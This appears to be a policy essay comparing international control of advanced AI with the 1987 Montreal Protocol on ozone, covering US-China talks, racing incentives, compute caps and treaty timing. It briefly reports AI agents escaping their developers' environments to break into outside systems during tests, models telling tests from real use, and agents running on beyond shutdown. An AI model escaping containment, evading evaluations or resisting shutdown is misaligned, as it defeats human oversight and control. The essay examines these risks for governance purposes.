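The ozone hole was also direct evidence of the harm that scientists had predicted, although the loss of ozone was larger than predicted and in a different place. The harm that AI researchers fear most is a permanent loss of human control, whereas the Hugging Face break-in was a crime against one company. The break-in is more like finding chlorine in the stratosphere than finding ozone missing. It supports one step in the predicted mechanism, that agents can get out of the environment where their developers mean to keep them, but it did not test the later steps.

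Scientists could compare the ozone hole with measurements going back to 1956 and check it again every spring. AI incidents have no comparable record. Companies run most of the tests, and until recently few agents were capable enough to cause this kind of trouble, so a rise in reports could reflect more testing as well as more danger. Bengio and colleagues add that AI models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities, a problem that ozone measurements did not have.

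The incidents are therefore weaker evidence than the ozone hole was. They may be just as useful politically, because delegates in 1987 did not know what had caused the hole either, and it still alarmed some of them.

### What governments did next

The Associated Press reported that by late September 2026 Trump and six technology companies had signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as are most other arrangements for managing AI's risks, although Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law.

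The United States and China also agreed that month to hold what the White House calls a “Super Intelligence Dialogue”, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also planned a channel for warning each other about incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries also expected to exchange “best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release”.

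Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called for the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. But neither side put the military agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

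The dialogue partly overlaps with the Vienna Convention, but the Convention was a signed treaty, and its delegates also set a target date for a protocol on CFCs. Bessent described no limits on what either country may build and no date for agreeing on such limits.

Trump seems unlikely to seek them. VOA quotes him as opposing “any form of globalist regulation” and calling the technology “almost completely good”, though he also said it had “some bad elements” and needed watching. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about losing control. American supporters of a limit on AI are in a weaker position than supporters of CFC controls were, because although Reagan's administration was also divided, its State Department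 had approved a plan for deep cuts in November 1986.

### What restraint would cost

Unlike CFC users, people who want more capable AI would have no full substitute for it. But under a limit on new systems, they could keep using the existing ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In that respect, the public would give up less under a cap on AI than under the Montreal Protocol, which took away products that people were already buying.

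The main cost of an AI treaty would be benefits that arrive later or never. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other advances forward by years or decades. They mention the cost of delay but don't estimate it. If advanced AI added one percentage point a year to American economic growth, a treaty that delayed it by one year would lower output in a $30 trillion economy by about $300 billion in every later year. EPA estimated that the ozone treaty would cost the United States $21 billion in total, in 1985 dollars. The assumed AI growth may never happen, but a government that expects similar growth will want much stronger evidence of danger than Reagan's economists needed.

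AI companies might object less than these costs suggest. The EPA warned that limits on CFCs could enrich existing producers by making their product scarce, and a cap on AI could likewise protect today's leading companies from new competitors. Chan and colleagues see a related danger that badly designed rules could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

### Would a country gain by holding back alone?

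American officials could expect the United States to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. To see whether the same could be true of AI, suppose two countries must each decide whether to race towards much more capable AI or hold back. The numbers are invented, as in the earlier example of two countries cutting pollution.

One possibility is that the main danger falls on everyone, including the country that builds the system. In a simple example, racing brings a country economic gains of 3 but creates a danger that lowers each country's payoff by 4. A country that races alone ends up with −1 and its rival with −4. If both race, each gains 3 and loses 8, for a total of −5. Whatever its rival does, a country is better off by 1 if it holds back.

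Suppose also that a country racing alone gains a decisive advantage, such as the ability to disable its rival's defences. This raises the leader's payoff by 6 and lowers the other country's by 6. If both race at the same speed, neither gets the advantage.

| Choice | Shared danger only | Shared danger and decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races | −1 for the racer, −4 for the other | 5 for the racer, −10 for the other |
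| Both race | −5 each | −5 each |

With the decisive advantage, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gets it 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −5 instead of −10 if its rival races. So both race and end up at −5, when both could have had 0 by holding back. According to Sunstein, the ozone negotiators did not face this prisoner's dilemma.

The result also depends on how likely each government thinks disaster is. An expected loss of 4 from the danger could represent a 4% chance of a disaster with a loss of 100. A government that expects only the economic gains should then hold back if it puts the chance above 3%. If it could also win a decisive advantage, the threshold rises to 9%. In either case, both governments would hold back at Christiano's estimate of about 50% and race at 1%. A country's interest therefore depends on disputed forecasts, much as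 the American calculation of benefits in 1987 depended on projections of ozone loss.

Nobody knows whether the decisive advantage is real. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also think the spread of AI to other countries could preserve the balance of power. Finke assumes American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. At today's pace, that lead may not last long enough to matter. But if American research became ten times as fast and Chinese research did not, seven months would produce almost six years of progress at today's pace.

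Rivals might also prevent anyone from using a lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening to attack the computer systems needed to achieve it. If the threat worked, the table would no longer include a decisive advantage, and holding back would again be worthwhile. But Chan and colleagues warn that fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke a pre-emptive attack, a risk that the table leaves out.

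A treaty would also have to look fair to the country that is behind. The same review describes the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. China could see a cap on AI that froze a seven-month American lead in much the same way. In the CFC negotiations, by contrast, the EC and the Toronto Group were arguing over market share, and neither side feared that the other would use CFCs to dominate it.

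### Counting chips instead of tonnes

The ozone negotiators faced few producers and could count the chemicals in tonnes. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, and it depends on specialised chips that governments can count. Researchers compare these chips with the uranium and plutonium that nuclear treaties control, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. The United States already restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, although VOA reports that it has licensed some, such as Nvidia's H200.

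The difficulty with counting computing power is that the same amount can do more as software improves. A tonne of CFC-12 could destroy as much ozone in 1998 as in 1986, but an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite implies that better software halves the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability about every 4.5 months. If that continued, developers could do about 6 times as much with the same computing power after one year, 40 times as much after two and 10,000 times as much after five. Finke accepts that, for this reason, a cap on computing power would not stop progress.

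The trend would probably be slower under a cap, because some improvements only help when developers also use more computing power. But if the trend held, a cap meant to keep AI at its present level would have to halve every 4.5 months. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries had nine years to halve their use of CFCs.

Using AI is also getting cheaper. The price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. Open models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, according to an analysis that Chan and colleagues cite. Once a developer has released an open model, nobody can recall all the copies, just as nobody can take CFCs back out of the air. Governments could control the most advanced models through a few companies, but they would need a separate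 plan for what others could build or copy a few months later.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing what the leading companies are doing. CFC makers sold their product, so their sales showed roughly how much would reach the atmosphere. AI companies use their newest systems for their own research first. Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, but it published that figure voluntarily. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory and placing independent auditors inside some companies.

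### Would there be time to tighten the limits?

Governments could start with a 50% cut in CFCs because they had time to find out whether it was enough. But they were slow by the standards of AI. A full round of the Protocol's review procedure takes about 18 months, while on the central estimate above, AI progress would become ten times as fast in about 17 months.

Starting a treaty would take even longer. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months after the report of the ozone hole. If they took as long after the Hugging Face break-in, they would agree on their first limits on AI in November 2028. If the trend that Chan and colleagues extrapolate continues, AI systems would by then already be completing research tasks that take experts months.

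Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that automated research could speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. A review every four years would then be useless, and even an annual one might miss important changes.

Progress may be much slower. Large training runs can take three months or more, and research in fields such as biology depends on experiments that AI cannot rush. AI could also become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it surpassed humans at everything else, which would give governments warning. In the slow case calculated earlier, where nine doublings take about eight years, an arrangement like Montreal's would have time for several reviews.

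CFCs go on doing damage long after factories close, whereas the danger from a dangerous AI research programme would stop growing at once if governments stopped the programme in time. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular research in data centres. They also warn that more capable agents could keep running outside their developers' systems, and Christiano argues that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds.

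Governments could avoid some of the delay by agreeing in advance what would trigger tighter limits, for example a measured jump in the share of research that AI does by itself. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures beforehand and activating them as evidence appears. A treaty with such triggers would resemble the Protocol's automatic cuts more than its reviews. Christiano thinks governments should probably slow AI down already, so that they have a working way to do it by the time they need one.

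### Fit, misfit and unknown

| Condition in 1987 | AI in late 2026 | Result | Best reply to a misfit, or what would settle an unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models turned emissions into ozone loss | Trends in capability, but no accepted way to turn them into harm | Misfit | Governments can take a first step without a precise forecast, and the ozone models had themselves missed the hole |
| An international assessment that NASA had organised | An international report, without the United States among the listed nominating countries | Partial fit | American companies and scientists already take part |
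| An ozone hole whose cause was in dispute | Agents broke into outside systems during tests | Unknown | Whether such incidents recur after companies improve their safeguards |
| Substitutes expected for many uses | No full substitute for more capable AI | Misfit | People can keep using existing systems, and governments can exempt valuable uses |
| The United States gained even by acting alone | Depends on the chance of disaster and the value of a lead | Unknown | Better estimates of the danger, and evidence of how long a lead lasts |
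| A few CFC producers | A few frontier companies, with open models months behind | Partial fit | Limits on the leaders would also slow those who copy them |
| A tonne did the same damage every year | The same computing power achieves more each year | Misfit | Lower the cap on a schedule and test what systems can do |
| Years in which to tighten the limits | Anything from months to many years | Unknown | Compulsory data on how much research AI does and how fast it is improving |
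| A date for negotiating binding limits | A bilateral dialogue with no such date | Misfit | The Toronto Group also began with a few countries, and others can join later |
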